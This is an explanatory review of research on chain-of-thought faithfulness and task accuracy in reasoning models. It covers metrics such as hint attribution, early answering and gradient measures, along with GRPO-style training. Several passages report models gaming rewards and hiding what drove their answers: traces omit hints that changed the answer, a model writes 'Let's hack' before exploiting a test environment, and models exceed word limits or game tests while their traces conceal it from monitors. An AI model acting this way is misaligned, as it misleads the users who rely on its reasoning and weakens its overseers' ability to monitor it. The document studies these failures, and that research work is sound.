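# Faithful reasoning and task accuracy in language models: the trade-off, and training against several listeners

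## What the two aims are and how models are trained for them

A language model is a neural network that continues text. Given a prompt, it computes a probability for every possible next token (a word or a piece of one), picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process. Models solve harder problems when they write out intermediate steps before the answer, and developers now train "reasoning models" to do this at length. The intermediate text is called the reasoning trace or chain of thought.

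Users and developers want two things from such a model. The first is task accuracy, the share of questions it answers correctly. The second is faithfulness, the degree to which the trace of its reasoning reflects the computation that produced the answer. A faithful trace lets a doctor, for example, check the grounds for a suggested diagnosis as well as the diagnosis itself.

The trace is part of the model's computation and works as a scratchpad, since every token the model writes becomes input for the tokens after it. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) point out in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* that in a transformer, the architecture behind nearly all leading models, information can pass from later layers back to earlier ones only through the text, so a long enough chain of serial steps has to go through it. The trace can still be a bad account of the computation, because the answer's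 tokens can also draw on the prompt directly, and the trace doesn't record the many layers of arithmetic that produce each token.

### A hint that the trace leaves out

Suppose a model answers B to a multiple-choice question, and its reasoning trace argues for B. When a sentence is added before the question saying that a Stanford professor thinks the answer is C, the model answers C. Its new trace goes through the facts, weighs the options and arrives at C without mentioning the professor. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (Zaman and Srivastava, 2025) used this set-up with the model always taking its most probable token, which removes chance variation between the two runs. The hint therefore changed the answer, but someone who reads only the trace will believe that the model chose C because of the facts.

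Jia, Benton and Easley (2026), in *Faithfulness as Information Flow*, describe the failure in terms of how information reaches the answer. In faithful reasoning, everything in the prompt that bears on the answer reaches it through the trace. In the hint case, some of that information bypasses the trace. This account is probably too simple for some cases. *Thought Branches* (2025) notes that a hint might also act as a slight bias that builds up sentence by sentence, so that it influences the trace but is never mentioned there.

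Such omissions are common, but their frequency varies widely between models. In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) tested 12 reasoning models with publicly available weights and found that, when a hint had changed the answer, the rate at which models acknowledged it ranged from 39.7% to 89.9%. A keyword count in the same study found acknowledgements in about 87.5% of the thinking text but only 28.6% of the answer text shown after it.

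### What faithfulness is not

*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) gives the standard definitions. It predates the wide use of reasoning traces and is about explanations of model predictions in general. An explanation is faithful if it accurately represents the reasoning process behind the prediction, and plausible if it convinces people. Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that human raters cannot measure faithfulness, because raters who understood how the model worked would not need the explanation. The raters are therefore grading plausibility.

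*Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues, 2025) gives a good case in which the two diverge without a planted hint. The researchers asked Gemini 2.5 Flash whether the Ajay River, in India, lies south of the Salar de Arizaro, a salt flat in Argentina. In its trace, the model noted that India is in the northern hemisphere and Argentina in the southern, and concluded No. They then asked whether the salt flat lies south of the river. This time the model argued that places on different continents are not south of one another in any meaningful sense, and again concluded No. In 200 samples of each question, it answered No 198 times to the first and 126 times to the second. Each trace looks fine alone, but together they look like arguments found for an answer the model already leaned towards. Arcuschin and colleagues concede that they have not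 settled the direction of cause, since rewording a question can also change which facts a model recalls. That explanation fits this pair poorly, because both traces place the river in India and the salt flat in Argentina, and only the standard for judging whether one place is south of another changes.

Legibility is how easily a reader can follow the trace, whether or not it is faithful. Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues (2025), in *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, score it from 0 to 4 and give full marks even to confused or mistaken reasoning, so long as a person can follow it. The trace in the hint example is perfectly legible but unfaithful. Conversely, a derivation written in Base64, which encodes text as strings of letters and digits, might record the computation exactly, though nobody could read it unaided. Another language model can grade legibility from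 the text alone, but Emmons and colleagues stress that faithfulness can't be tested this directly, because nobody can yet read a model's internal computation as a reasoning process.

Monitorability is how well an overseer can detect behaviour of interest by reading the trace. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (2026) treats it as a prediction task in which a monitor tries to infer specified properties of the model's actions, such as whether an action is harmful. A trace can support this even if it omits much of the computation. For example, models that exploit a flaw in their test environment have written things like "Let's hack" in their traces, and a monitor needs little more than that line to detect the exploit. Korbak and colleagues therefore hold that a trace need not represent the reasoning completely to be worth monitoring. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) documents the opposite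 case, in which a reasoning model's traces assert no false cause for an action but give a reader no way to predict the action.

Researchers disagree about whether those last traces are unfaithful. Jia and colleagues would count them as failures because they require completeness, meaning that once you have the trace $C$, the prompt $P$ should add almost no information about the answer $A$, or $I(P; A \mid C) \approx 0$. Zaman and Srivastava object that any trace must leave things out, because it compresses a computation spread across a whole network into a series of sentences. In their view, an unmentioned hint shows that the trace is incomplete but does not by itself show that it is unfaithful. Under either definition, leaving out a hint that changed the answer is serious for a user who relied on the trace. The definition also matters for training. Zaman and Srivastava warn that a developer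 who equates faithfulness with naming hints may end up with a model whose traces name hints but otherwise reveal no more about what drove its answer. Jacovi and Goldberg had already argued for treating faithfulness as a matter of degree, because every explanation is an approximation and none would meet a strict standard.

Reasoning is logically valid if each step follows from the ones before. Invalid steps and unfaithful ones often occur together. Arcuschin and colleagues gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet a competition problem that asks for which $n$ the equation $2a^n + 3b^n = 4c^n$ has solutions in positive integers. The model found a solution for $n = 1$, tried one combination for $n = 2$, which failed, and then claimed that careful examination ruled out every $n \geq 2$. Its final answer, $n = 1$, is correct, but it gave no proof and did not carry out the examination it claimed.

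A trace can have either property without the other. In an arithmetic task that Jia and colleagues use for training, the prompt includes a professor's guess that is right three times out of four. A model could copy a correct guess and then write a flawless multiplication above it. Every step would be valid, but the trace would misreport where the number came from. A trace that admits to picking option B at random contains no argument, but it is accurate, so Emmons and colleagues give such traces full marks for coverage (whether the trace contains all the reasoning behind the answer).

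About 6.7% of the answer labels in MMLU, a widely used multiple-choice benchmark, are wrong. Young notes that these errors distort measured accuracy but not measured faithfulness, because whether a trace mentions the hint does not depend on the answer key.

Many papers also call an output "faithful" when it agrees with the user's input, such as a summary that adds nothing to the document it summarises. This second meaning makes literature searches harder. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) calls it input faithfulness and criticises researchers for confusing it with faithful reasoning. A summary can agree with its document even when the reasoning trace before it misdescribes how the model chose what to include.

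### The training tools

Training adjusts the model's weights, the numbers in its matrices. In supervised fine-tuning the developer supplies prompts $x$ together with the desired output $y$, and the training procedure lowers the loss

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\sum_{i} \log p_\theta(y_i \mid x, y_{<i}),$$

where $\theta$ stands for the weights and $p_\theta(y_i \mid x, y_{<i})$ is the probability the model gives to the $i$-th desired token after seeing everything before it. A token at probability 0.5 adds 0.69 to the loss, a token at 0.9 only 0.11. The developer can choose which positions enter the sum: all of them, or for instance only the tokens of the final answer. If the sum includes the trace, the model learns to imitate reasoning that someone else wrote, and nothing in the loss compares that reasoning with the model's own computation.

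Reinforcement learning needs no model solution. The model writes its own outputs, a reward function scores them, and the update makes high-scoring outputs more likely. For mathematics or code the reward can come from a plain check, such as comparing the answer with a key or running the program against tests. *Tulu 3* (2024) introduced the name "reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards" for this and maximises the average of

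$$v(x, y) - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\left[\pi_\theta(y \mid x) \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\right].$$

Here $v$ is the result of the check, and the second term, with strength $\beta$, penalizes the model for drifting from a reference version of itself.

The algorithm that recurs in work on faithfulness is Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO, which first appeared in DeepSeekMath, a project of the Chinese company DeepSeek. For a single prompt the model writes a group of $G$ responses, each with its own trace and answer, and the reward function gives response $i$ a score $r_i$. The response's advantage is

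$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{r_i - \operatorname{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\operatorname{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}.$$

The update raises the probability of tokens in responses with a positive advantage and lowers it for tokens in the other responses. A clipping rule removes the incentive to change any token's probability by much in a single update. Older methods trained a second network, the critic, to estimate the expected reward. GRPO uses the group's mean reward instead.

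Suppose $G = 8$, with reward 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, and two of the eight responses are correct. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433, so each correct response gets an advantage of about $+1.73$ and each wrong one about $-0.58$. Code that divides by $G - 1$ when computing the standard deviation gives $+1.62$ and $-0.54$ instead, and *OR Else* (2026) lists this convention among the things that affect the estimate. If all eight responses are correct, or all eight are wrong, every numerator is zero, and a small constant in the denominator prevents division by zero. Every advantage is then zero, so the prompt provides no training signal. *Reasoning Curriculum* (2025) therefore keeps only groups with at least one correct and one incorrect response.

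The advantage applies to every token of a response, including the trace. Suppose one of the two correct responses worked the problem out, while the other copied the professor's guess and added plausible arithmetic to support it. Both responses get the same advantage, $+1.73$. The formula does not depend on what the reward measures, so a developer who wants to reward some property of the trace can replace $r_i$ with a score for that property and leave the rest of the algorithm unchanged.

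Developers often combine the two kinds of training. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes R1-Zero, a first model that DeepSeek trained by reinforcement learning alone. It reasoned well, but its traces were hard to read and mixed languages. For its successor, R1, DeepSeek collected thousands of examples of readable, conversational thinking, added a reward for keeping to one language, and followed with further rounds of fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. These changes addressed legibility. The rewards in the reasoning stage covered accuracy, format and language consistency, but did not measure whether the trace matched the computation behind it.

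Updating all of a large model's weights takes a lot of memory. *LoRA* (2021) introduced low-rank adaptation, which freezes an existing weight matrix $W_0$ and trains only a correction to it, called an adapter. The correction is the product of two thin matrices, $\Delta W = BA$. *Bayesian Low-rank Adaptation for Large Language Models* (2023) gives typical sizes. For a matrix of 4,096 by 4,096 and an inner dimension of 8, the correction has $8 \times (4096 + 4096) = 65{,}536$ trainable numbers, compared with nearly 16.8 million in the full matrix. After training, the developer can add $BA$ to $W_0$, so the model runs as fast as before.

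### Where the two aims meet

A reward for correct answers affects the reasoning trace only through the answer. Korbak and colleagues see some benefit in this because nothing pushes the trace to look presentable, and they worry that supervising the trace directly might make it less faithful. Arcuschin and colleagues, however, expect illogical shortcuts to persist because answer-only training rewards neither sound intermediate steps nor putting the reasoning into words. A reward on the trace alone leaves the answer unchecked.

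Sivakumaran, Yu and colleagues (2026) report in *Balancing Faithfulness and Performance in Reasoning via Multi-Listener Soft Execution* that training a model for faithful reasoning reduces its task accuracy, and that training it for accuracy reduces its faithfulness. They propose REMUL, a method that rewards a model when other models can continue its unfinished reasoning trace and reach the same answer. How does training for one aim affect the other, and how much of the loss can a better training method avoid?

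## Measuring faithfulness alongside accuracy

Task accuracy is easy to measure when the questions come with an answer key. There is no such key for faithfulness, so researchers change the prompt or the trace and see what happens to the answer. Each test catches only some kinds of unfaithful trace. The results of several tests also depend on the model's accuracy, which makes it harder to tell whether training for either faithfulness or accuracy reduces the other.

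### Hint attribution

The tester asks each question with and without a hint, which is a suggested answer, and keeps only the questions on which the model's answer changed. Hint attribution is the share of these questions for which the model's reasoning trace mentions the hint. A high score suggests that the traces include what influences the model's answers.

Counting only changed answers is reasonable because a hint that changed nothing may have had no influence to report. But the denominator, the number of changed answers, then depends on the model. Suppose a hint changes 100 of a model's 200 answers, and 60 of those 100 traces mention it. After training, the hint changes only 40 answers, and 20 of those traces mention it. Hint attribution has fallen from 60% to 50%, although the number of answers changed by an unmentioned hint has halved, from 40 to 20. The denominator can also be small.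 Sivakumaran and colleagues gave hints to the open-weight model Qwen3-14B on 120 questions from BIG-Bench Extra Hard, a set of difficult reasoning problems. The hints changed 60 answers, so a single trace moves the score by 1.7 points.

The result also depends on which answer changes are counted. Zaman and Srivastava hint at a randomly chosen option other than the model's first answer, and count only switches to that option. Sivakumaran and colleagues count any change, and their prompt template always hints at the correct answer. Such a hint should change only answers that were wrong at first. But on 250 murder mysteries, the untrained model answered 65.8% correctly, which leaves about 86 wrong answers, and 144 answers changed under the hint. At least 58 or so must therefore have gone from right to wrong. The model's random sampling could produce such changes, or perhaps some hints departed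 from the template. If sampling is the cause, the denominator includes many traces that had no hint influence to report.

A model can also mention a hint without giving it as the reason for changing its answer. Sivakumaran and colleagues set out to count traces where the model gives that reason, but they detect them with a list of phrases that includes "You said", "I agree" and "Hint". A trace where the model mentions the hint and then claims to ignore it would count as a success.

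Zaman and Srivastava used a language model as the judge to avoid this problem, but their judge was weak. It agreed with their own labels 80% of the time, which is possible even for a weak judge if most traces don't name the hint. Its precision was 36%, so nearly two thirds of the traces it marked as naming the hint did not name it. Its recall was 31%, so it missed more than two thirds of the traces that did. They reran two of their main comparisons on traces that contained no hint words, and the conclusions held.

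*Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (Bürger, Komorowski and colleagues, 2026) uses a finer scheme for tasks such as medical diagnosis. Models often restate all of a patient's details at the start of a trace and then ignore some of them, so the judge labels each detail as not mentioned, mentioned or influential, and only those labelled influential count. The judge agreed with hand labels between 93.4% and 95.0% of the time, depending on the dataset.

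### Is an omission always unfaithful?

Zaman and Srivastava accept that models often leave hints out of their reasoning traces. On three question-answering datasets, the hint test labelled at least 80% of their smaller models' traces unfaithful. They dispute that label by looking for signs that the traces still affected the answer.

In one check, they replaced the whole trace with three dots. The answer changed in more than 20% of the flagged cases in many settings, and in as many as 60% for one model. So the models were using some of these traces, though a trace can affect the answer and still hide the hint.

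Causal mediation analysis gets closer to the point. It separates the effect that a hint has on the answer directly from the effect it has through the trace. Let $x$ be the plain prompt and $c$ the trace written for it, $x_h$ and $c_h$ the versions with the hint, and $p_h$ the probability of the hinted answer. Then, averaging over questions,

$$\text{direct effect} = p_h(x_h, c) - p_h(x, c), \qquad \text{indirect effect} = p_h(x, c_h) - p_h(x, c).$$

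To measure the direct effect, the researchers add the hint to the prompt but keep the trace the model wrote without it. To measure the indirect effect, they leave the hint out of the prompt but use the trace the model wrote with it. If the hinted answer has probability 0.10 at first, 0.30 after the first change and 0.45 after the second, the direct effect is 0.20 and the indirect effect is 0.35. With the professor hint, the indirect effect was reliably different from zero for all three smaller models on all three datasets. The hint had changed the reasoning in ways that affected the answer, even though the traces did not mention the hint.

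Their argument from repeated sampling is weaker. They drew 128 traces per question and estimated the chance that at least one of $k$ traces names the hint, a measure they call faithful@k. For gemma-3-4b-it, a small Google model, faithful@k came close to 0.9 at $k = 16$ with the professor hint. It hardly rose for the smaller models when the hint was in the prompt's metadata or marked by black squares. Zaman and Srivastava take the rise as a sign that single traces are incomplete rather than unfaithful. But a user normally sees only one trace, and faithful@k can never fall as $k$ grows, whatever the cause of the omissions. If every trace had an independent 10% chance of naming the hint, 16 traces would give $1 - 0.9^{16} \approx 0.81$. A near-zero chance per trace would also explain the flat curves.

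The mediation result shows that a trace can affect the model's answer without naming the hint. Zaman and Srivastava suggest using hint attribution to test whether a model reports a known influence, which seems right.

### Early answering and added mistakes

Two older tests alter the trace and keep the prompt unchanged. Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) designed them in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* to detect post-hoc reasoning, which a model writes after its conclusion is settled. The researchers used a 175-billion-parameter model on eight multiple-choice datasets and sampled 100 traces per question.

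For early answering, Lanham and colleagues cut each trace after every sentence, starting from an empty trace, and made the model answer at each cut. They then plotted how often the early answer matched the answer the model gave after its full trace, whether or not that answer was right. The area over the curve, or AOC, is the area between this line and the top of the graph. If the model gives its final answer from the start, the line runs along the top and the AOC is 0. If it needs most of the trace to get there, the AOC is high, which researchers read as greater reliance on the trace. They computed the area separately for traces of each length and averaged the results, weighting each length by how common it was.

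To test added mistakes, another model rewrote one sentence of the trace to contain an error, and the original model continued from there and answered again. In one question, 30% of a fictional people own a television and 24% of those own at least four. The correct answer was 7.2%. When the inserted error changed 24% to 20%, the model calculated 6%, which was not an option, and chose 4.67%. The AOC is again calculated from how often the answer stays the same, so a high value means that mistakes in the trace tend to change the answer.

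The scores varied greatly between datasets. Early-answering AOC was 0.44 on AQuA, a set of algebra problems, and 0.02 on ARC Easy, a set of grade-school science questions. Added-mistake AOC was 0.52 on AQuA and 0.07 on ARC Easy. The model scored 96% on ARC Easy with or without a trace, so it had little need to reason in text. A low AOC there means the trace made little difference to the answer, but the trace could still accurately describe the model's reasons. Lanham and colleagues make this point, and add that reasoning that isn't post-hoc can still be unfaithful.

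The added-mistake test can also mis-score modern reasoning models, because they often check and revise their steps. A model that corrects the inserted error will keep its original answer and get a low AOC, just like a model that never used the trace, while a model that copies any error it is given will score well.

### How accuracy gets into the scores

Sivakumaran and colleagues cite Lanham and colleagues for both AOC measures but describe a different curve. They cut the trace at 20% intervals and measure accuracy at each point, so they compare the model's answers with the answer key instead of with its own final answer. This can change which model looks more faithful.

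Suppose two hypothetical models rely on their traces to exactly the same extent. With no trace, each gives its final answer 50% of the time, and this share rises by ten percentage points with each additional fifth of the trace. After the full trace, model A answers 80% of questions correctly and model B 60%. For simplicity, we assume that early answers match the final answer equally often whether the final answer is right or wrong, and that any early answer that differs from the final one is wrong.

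| Share of trace shown | Agreement, both models | Correct, model A | Correct, model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 50% | 40% | 30% |
| 20% | 60% | 48% | 36% |
| 40% | 70% | 56% | 42% |
| 60% | 80% | 64% | 48% |
| 80% | 90% | 72% | 54% |
| 100% | 100% | 80% | 60% |
| **AOC** | **0.25** | **0.40** | **0.55** |

The agreement curve gives both models 0.25. The correctness curve gives 0.40 to model A and 0.55 to model B, so the less accurate model looks more faithful. Under these assumptions, a model with accuracy $a$ gets

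$$\text{AOC}_{\text{correct}} = 1 - a\,(1 - \text{AOC}_{\text{agree}}).$$

A model that ignores its trace completely has an agreement AOC of 0 but a correctness AOC of $1 - a$, which is 0.70 for a model that is right 30% of the time. Training that changes accuracy will therefore move the correctness AOC in the opposite direction, even if the model's use of its trace stays the same. Dividing each curve by the model's full-trace accuracy removes this effect in this example.

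It is unclear whether Sivakumaran and colleagues did something of this kind. They report an early-answering AOC of 0.580 for untrained Qwen3-14B on BIG-Bench Extra Hard, where its accuracy is 31.3%. A plain correctness curve could give a value this low only if the model were more accurate on average with a shortened trace than with the full one.

Agreement curves have a milder version of the same problem. A more capable model can answer more questions without reasoning in text, so its early answers agree more often and its AOC falls. Bentham, Stringham and Marasović (2024), in *Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness as Disguised Accuracy*, studied this in three families of open models with up to 70 billion parameters. They measured unfaithfulness as the share of questions on which a model gives the same answer with and without a trace. Lanham and colleagues had used this measure in place of the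 full AOC tests, which take more computation.

They suspected that weak models looked unfaithful because they favoured a particular letter. A model that always answers A gives the same answer with and without a trace whatever the trace contains. So they shuffled the answer options, asked again without a trace, and measured how often the model chose the same letter as before. The normalized score is

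$$U_{\text{norm}} = \frac{\text{share of answers that are the same with and without a trace}}{\text{share of letters that stay the same after shuffling}}.$$

The normalized score correlated strongly with accuracy, with $R^2 = 0.74$, where 1 would mean the points lie on a straight line. The raw score had an $R^2$ of 0.025. Bentham and colleagues concluded that the normalized measure might largely reflect accuracy.

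The formula itself probably produces part of that correlation. A model that reliably finds the right option without a reasoning trace will still choose it after the options are shuffled, so on four-option questions it will repeat its old letter only about a quarter of the time. Dividing by that fraction multiplies its unfaithfulness score by about four. The model that always answers A has a denominator of 1, so its score doesn't change. The study also predates today's reasoning models. Its results are a good reason to check any faithfulness score against accuracy, but they don't show that all such scores actually measure accuracy.

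Later work tested the measures themselves. *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics* (Zaman and Srivastava, 2025) used model editing to produce pairs of explanations, one faithful and one not, and checked whether each measure could distinguish them. The measure that replaces the trace with filler dots worked best overall, but performance varied across tasks and models. Measures with a continuous scale generally did better than yes-or-no ones, though noise could affect them. Other researchers have since tried to define more precisely what makes a trace faithful.

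### Sufficiency, completeness and necessity

Jia and colleagues divide faithfulness into three properties relating the prompt $P$, the trace $C$ and the answer $A$. The trace is sufficient if it determines the answer, leaving little uncertainty $H(A \mid C)$. It is complete if it meets the condition given earlier, $I(P; A \mid C) \approx 0$. It is necessary if changing the trace would change the answer. A trace can have one of these properties without the others. A trace written to justify an answer the model has already chosen, for example, may be sufficient, because a reader can work out the answer from it, but it is not necessary.

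They measure these properties as follows.

| Property | Measure | More faithful if |
|---|---|---|
| Sufficiency | $H_q(A \mid C)$ | lower |
| Completeness | KL-DE $= D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p(A \mid P, C) \parallel p(A \mid C))$ | lower |
| Completeness | Grad-DE $= \sum_{t \in P} g_t \,/ \sum_t g_t$ | lower |
| Necessity | KL-Nec $= D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p(A \mid P, C) \parallel p(A \mid P))$ | higher |
| Necessity | Grad-Nec $= \sum_{t \in C} g_t \,/ \sum_t g_t$ | higher |

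To measure sufficiency, an outside model $q$ reads the trace and assigns a probability to each possible answer. If it gives 97% to one of four options and 1% to each of the others, the entropy is about 0.17, compared with 1.39 if it gives each option 25%.

The two KL measures use the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions are the same and grows as they differ. Jia and colleagues stop the answer tokens from attending to either the prompt or the trace, then use the divergence to measure how much the answer probabilities change. The gradient measures leave attention unchanged. They use $g_t$, which measures how strongly a tiny change in the model's representation of token $t$ would affect the loss on the answer, and calculate what share of this sensitivity falls on the prompt and what share on the trace.

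To validate the measures, Jia and colleagues needed two models that differed in faithfulness by some other standard. They gave hinted questions from GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, to Qwen3-8B and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-14B, and kept the cases in which the hint changed the answer. Four language models then judged whether each trace acknowledged the hint's influence. By this standard, 89.4% of Qwen's traces did so, compared with 54.3% of DeepSeek's. The entropy measure and both gradient measures also ranked Qwen as more faithful. KL-Nec separated the models clearly but ranked DeepSeek as more faithful.

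Jia and colleagues attribute the reversal to an unidentified bias in KL-Nec. The hint itself may be part of the explanation. If a model follows a hint and discloses this in its trace, removing the trace leaves the hint in the prompt, so the model may give the same answer again. KL-Nec would then be low even though the trace was honest.

KL-DE has a different weakness. In a model trained to repair code, it rose and fell with the model's certainty about its answer, so it didn't cleanly measure how much the answer bypassed the trace. For these reasons, Jia and colleagues rely mainly on the gradient measures and use the KL versions only when they can't access a model's weights.

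This validation is weak because a useless measure would still rank two models correctly half the time, and because the standard for the ranking was hint acknowledgement, which Zaman and Srivastava dispute. The gradient measures also add up sensitivity over tokens, so a trace could get a larger share just by being longer. Blocking the answer's direct access to the prompt doesn't remove everything the prompt contributed, because the model had access to the prompt when it computed its internal states for the trace tokens. Those states could carry a hint that the words leave out.

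### Necessary traces can still omit influences

Emmons and colleagues evaluate traces only on difficult tasks because they expect a model to write out the reasoning it needs. But Bürger and colleagues found that needing the trace isn't enough to make a model disclose its reasons there.

One of their tasks was to diagnose thyroid disease, choosing among 10 conditions on the basis of 22 patient attributes. They counted a trace as necessary only if the model gave the correct diagnosis with a probability below 1% when it had to answer without one. For each attribute, they compared $p_{11}$, the rate of correct answers with the attribute in the prompt, with $p_{01}$, the rate after they had removed it. In both conditions the model wrote a trace. The attribute must then have influenced at least this share of the correct answers:

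$$R = \frac{\max(0,\; p_{11} - p_{01})}{p_{11}}.$$

If the model is right 50% of the time with the attribute and 40% without it, $R$ is 0.2. The monitorability score is the share of correct answers whose traces credit the attribute, divided by $R$ and capped at 1. A score below 1 means the traces credit the attribute less often than it must have affected the answer. To reduce noise, the study used only cases in which removing the attribute lowered the rate of correct answers by more than 8 percentage points, and sampled up to 2,000 traces per condition.

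For Qwen3-8B, the patient's sex influenced at least 19% of correct answers with a necessary trace, and an attribute called "query on thyroxine" influenced at least 24%. Almost none of the traces included either attribute as a reason for the answer, and both scores were close to zero.

The model might have done the necessary reasoning in the trace and used the patient's sex only at the end. To check, Bürger and colleagues took traces written without the attribute and found where the model settled on an answer. They then added the attribute to the prompt, keeping the trace and its internal states fixed. This moved the answer by only about 7% of the attribute's total effect for sex and 14% for the thyroxine query. Most of the influence had therefore come through the trace, even though the trace still didn't cite the attribute as a reason.

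This result complicates the information-flow view. If nearly all of an attribute's influence passes through the trace, the prompt adds little once the trace is fixed, and the trace may look complete. But a doctor reading it still wouldn't know that the patient's sex had affected the diagnosis. In their mediation analysis, Zaman and Srivastava also found influences that passed through traces without being named in them. They concluded that such traces needn't be unfaithful, while Bürger and colleagues count them as failures of monitoring. Both can be right, because faithfulness here concerns how the model uses the trace, while monitoring concerns what a reader can learn from it.

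A model could also get a perfect monitorability score by calling every attribute influential, because the experiment can't establish that an attribute had no influence. Bürger and colleagues studied only harmless tasks and models of up to 31 billion parameters, and their experiments took about 5,000 hours of GPU time.

### Rating legibility

Legibility takes much less work to measure. Emmons and colleagues use an autorater prompt to score traces from 0 to 4 for legibility and coverage. A trace gets full marks for legibility only if it is in the same language as the question. The rater grades only traces that led to correct answers, so that confused attempts at problems beyond the model's ability don't lower the score.

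Emmons and colleagues checked the rater by damaging good traces: they encoded some in Base64, rewrote some in an invented language and deleted important steps from others. Legibility scores fell to between 0% and 50% of the maximum when the text was made hard to read. Coverage scores fell when reasoning was removed, often with little change in legibility. These checks show that the rater detects severe damage, but they are weaker evidence that it detects small differences. Most undamaged traces score near the maximum, with average legibility ranging from 97.33% to 99.94% across five reasoning models.

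Selecting only correct answers also makes it harder to compare a model before and after training. A model that has become more accurate will contribute traces from harder questions. These traces may be more convoluted, so its legibility score could fall even if its writing on the old questions is unchanged. Emmons and colleagues used Gemini 2.5 Pro as the rater, while Sivakumaran and colleagues used the smaller GPT-OSS 20B with the same prompt, so their scores are not directly comparable.

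Coverage differs from completeness because it concerns what a reader would need, and the rater can't see what the model used. A trace for a thyroid case could give a full medical argument for the right diagnosis and earn full marks for coverage while omitting that the patient's sex influenced the model's answer.

### Which measures to combine

A developer who trains for both accuracy and faithfulness needs to measure accuracy on unhinted questions, whether traces disclose what influenced the answers, and whether the answers depend on the traces. Training can raise the score on one faithfulness test while lowering it on another. When Sivakumaran and colleagues rewarded a model directly for mentioning hints, it mentioned them more often, but it scored lower on AOC, which measures how much answers depend on traces.

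Hint attribution is a practical measure of disclosure if the hint points to a randomly chosen option and a judge that the developer has checked by hand can tell crediting the hint from only mentioning it. The developer should report how many answers changed and how often the model switched to the hinted option, alongside the attribution rate. Otherwise, a change in how easily hints sway the model can look like a change in honesty. Removing real attributes, as Bürger and colleagues did, tests influences that nobody planted, but the cost will probably limit it to a final evaluation.

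To measure dependence on the trace, early answering should score agreement with the model's own full-trace answer. The comparison before and after training works best on questions that both versions of the model answer correctly with a full trace. On those questions the agreement and correctness curves are the same, so a difference in overall accuracy can't change the score by itself. Accuracy without any trace should be reported with this result, because a model that has learned to answer more questions unaided will have a lower AOC even if its traces are no less honest. The added-mistakes test and the gradient measures are useful cross-checks because different things can distort them. Noticing and correcting an error affects only the added-mistakes test, while trace length may distort the gradient measures.

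The legibility rater can catch traces that have drifted into another language or gibberish, which the other tests might miss. Sufficiency deserves less weight when the training method is REMUL, which already rewards traces from which other models can reach the speaker's answer. A good sufficiency score then mostly confirms that the training worked as intended.

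## Why training for one aim can cost the other

Sivakumaran and colleagues found that training for faithfulness or accuracy alone reduced the other. Such a result can have several causes. A reward for right answers may let the trace become less faithful, because the reward doesn't depend on the trace. Requiring the model to write out every step may prevent computation that it does well without words. If a developer rewards both aims, the two rewards may favor conflicting changes to the same text. Some of the measured trade-off may also come from how researchers define faithfulness. These causes need different remedies, so it matters which of them apply to a given training run.

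### Rewarding the answer alone

Let $x$ be the question, $c$ the trace and $a$ the answer. If the reward $r$ depends only on the answer, the model's average reward on a question is

$$\mathbb{E}[r] = \sum_a r(a) \sum_c P(c \mid x)\, P(a \mid c, x).$$

The inner sum is the overall probability of answer $a$, whatever trace came before it. Two models with the same answer probabilities therefore earn the same reward, even if their traces relate to their answers differently. The reward favours neither faithful nor unfaithful traces, and researchers have seen traces become more faithful in some cases and less faithful in others.

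Yan and Hewitt (2026), in *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, give the clearest case of a reasoning trace diverging from the output. They trained three open-weight models with a correct reward and, in separate runs, with a flawed one. Both rewards scored only the output. In one task, the prompt set a word limit, and the flawed reward gave credit for exceeding it. In another, the model scored two responses that people had liked equally, and the flawed reward gave credit for favouring the one from Google's Gemini. In a coding task, it gave credit for programs that passed some of the tests but not all.

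The models misbehaved in an average of 87% of their outputs with the flawed rewards and 5% with the correct ones. A monitor model that read the traces flagged only 18% of the misbehaviour. On the word-limit task, the models usually planned a response within the limit in their traces, but then wrote as much as three times that length.

Exceeding the word limit takes no planning in words, so the model could learn to do it in the output while its trace still discussed the prompt. The monitor had more evidence in the coding task, because some traces contained a draft of the faulty program. But in other runs of the same models, the traces shrank to phrases like "Output code". Yan and Hewitt also deleted the word limit from the prompt, so that the prompt no longer contradicted the reward, but the monitor did no better on average.

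Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) had found much the same in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. They trained models in environments where a hint pointed to a wrong answer that earned the reward. The models learned to exploit the hint on more than 99% of prompts, but in five of the six environments they mentioned doing so less than 2% of the time.

Flawed rewards are an extreme case, since they teach the model something at odds with its instructions. In *RFEval*, Han, Lee and Do (2026) looked for a loss of faithfulness from ordinary training. They put a flawed argument for a different answer at the start of a model's reasoning trace and let the model continue. They counted the model as faithful on that question if the flawed argument changed its conclusion or its answer, and if its text was consistent both with and without the insertion. The model could change its position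 partway through only if it identified what was wrong. They ran this test on released 7-billion-parameter versions of two model families.

| Version | MiMo-7B | Olmo-3-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 59.3% | 65.9% |
| Supervised fine-tuning only | 60.1% | 61.4% |
| Reinforcement learning only | 58.7% | not tested |
| Fine-tuning, then reinforcement learning | 46.3% | 50.9% |

Reinforcement learning after fine-tuning came with a drop of about 14 points in MiMo and 10 in Olmo. These are the soundest comparisons in the table because the test only works on questions where the inserted argument contradicts the model's own answer, and the share of such questions hardly changed between the two stages. In contrast, MiMo with reinforcement learning alone scored almost the same as its base model, but on 54% of the questions, compared with 69% for the base model.

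The families still don't isolate the effect of the reward, because each training stage also used its own data. Han and colleagues suspect that current rewards favour accurate answers with incoherent traces. To support this, they scored outputs from four models in the DeepSeek-R1 family with an open-source reward for reasoning steps. Incoherent outputs scored slightly higher overall, at 0.67 against 0.63, but they did so for only two of the four models, so the evidence is weak.

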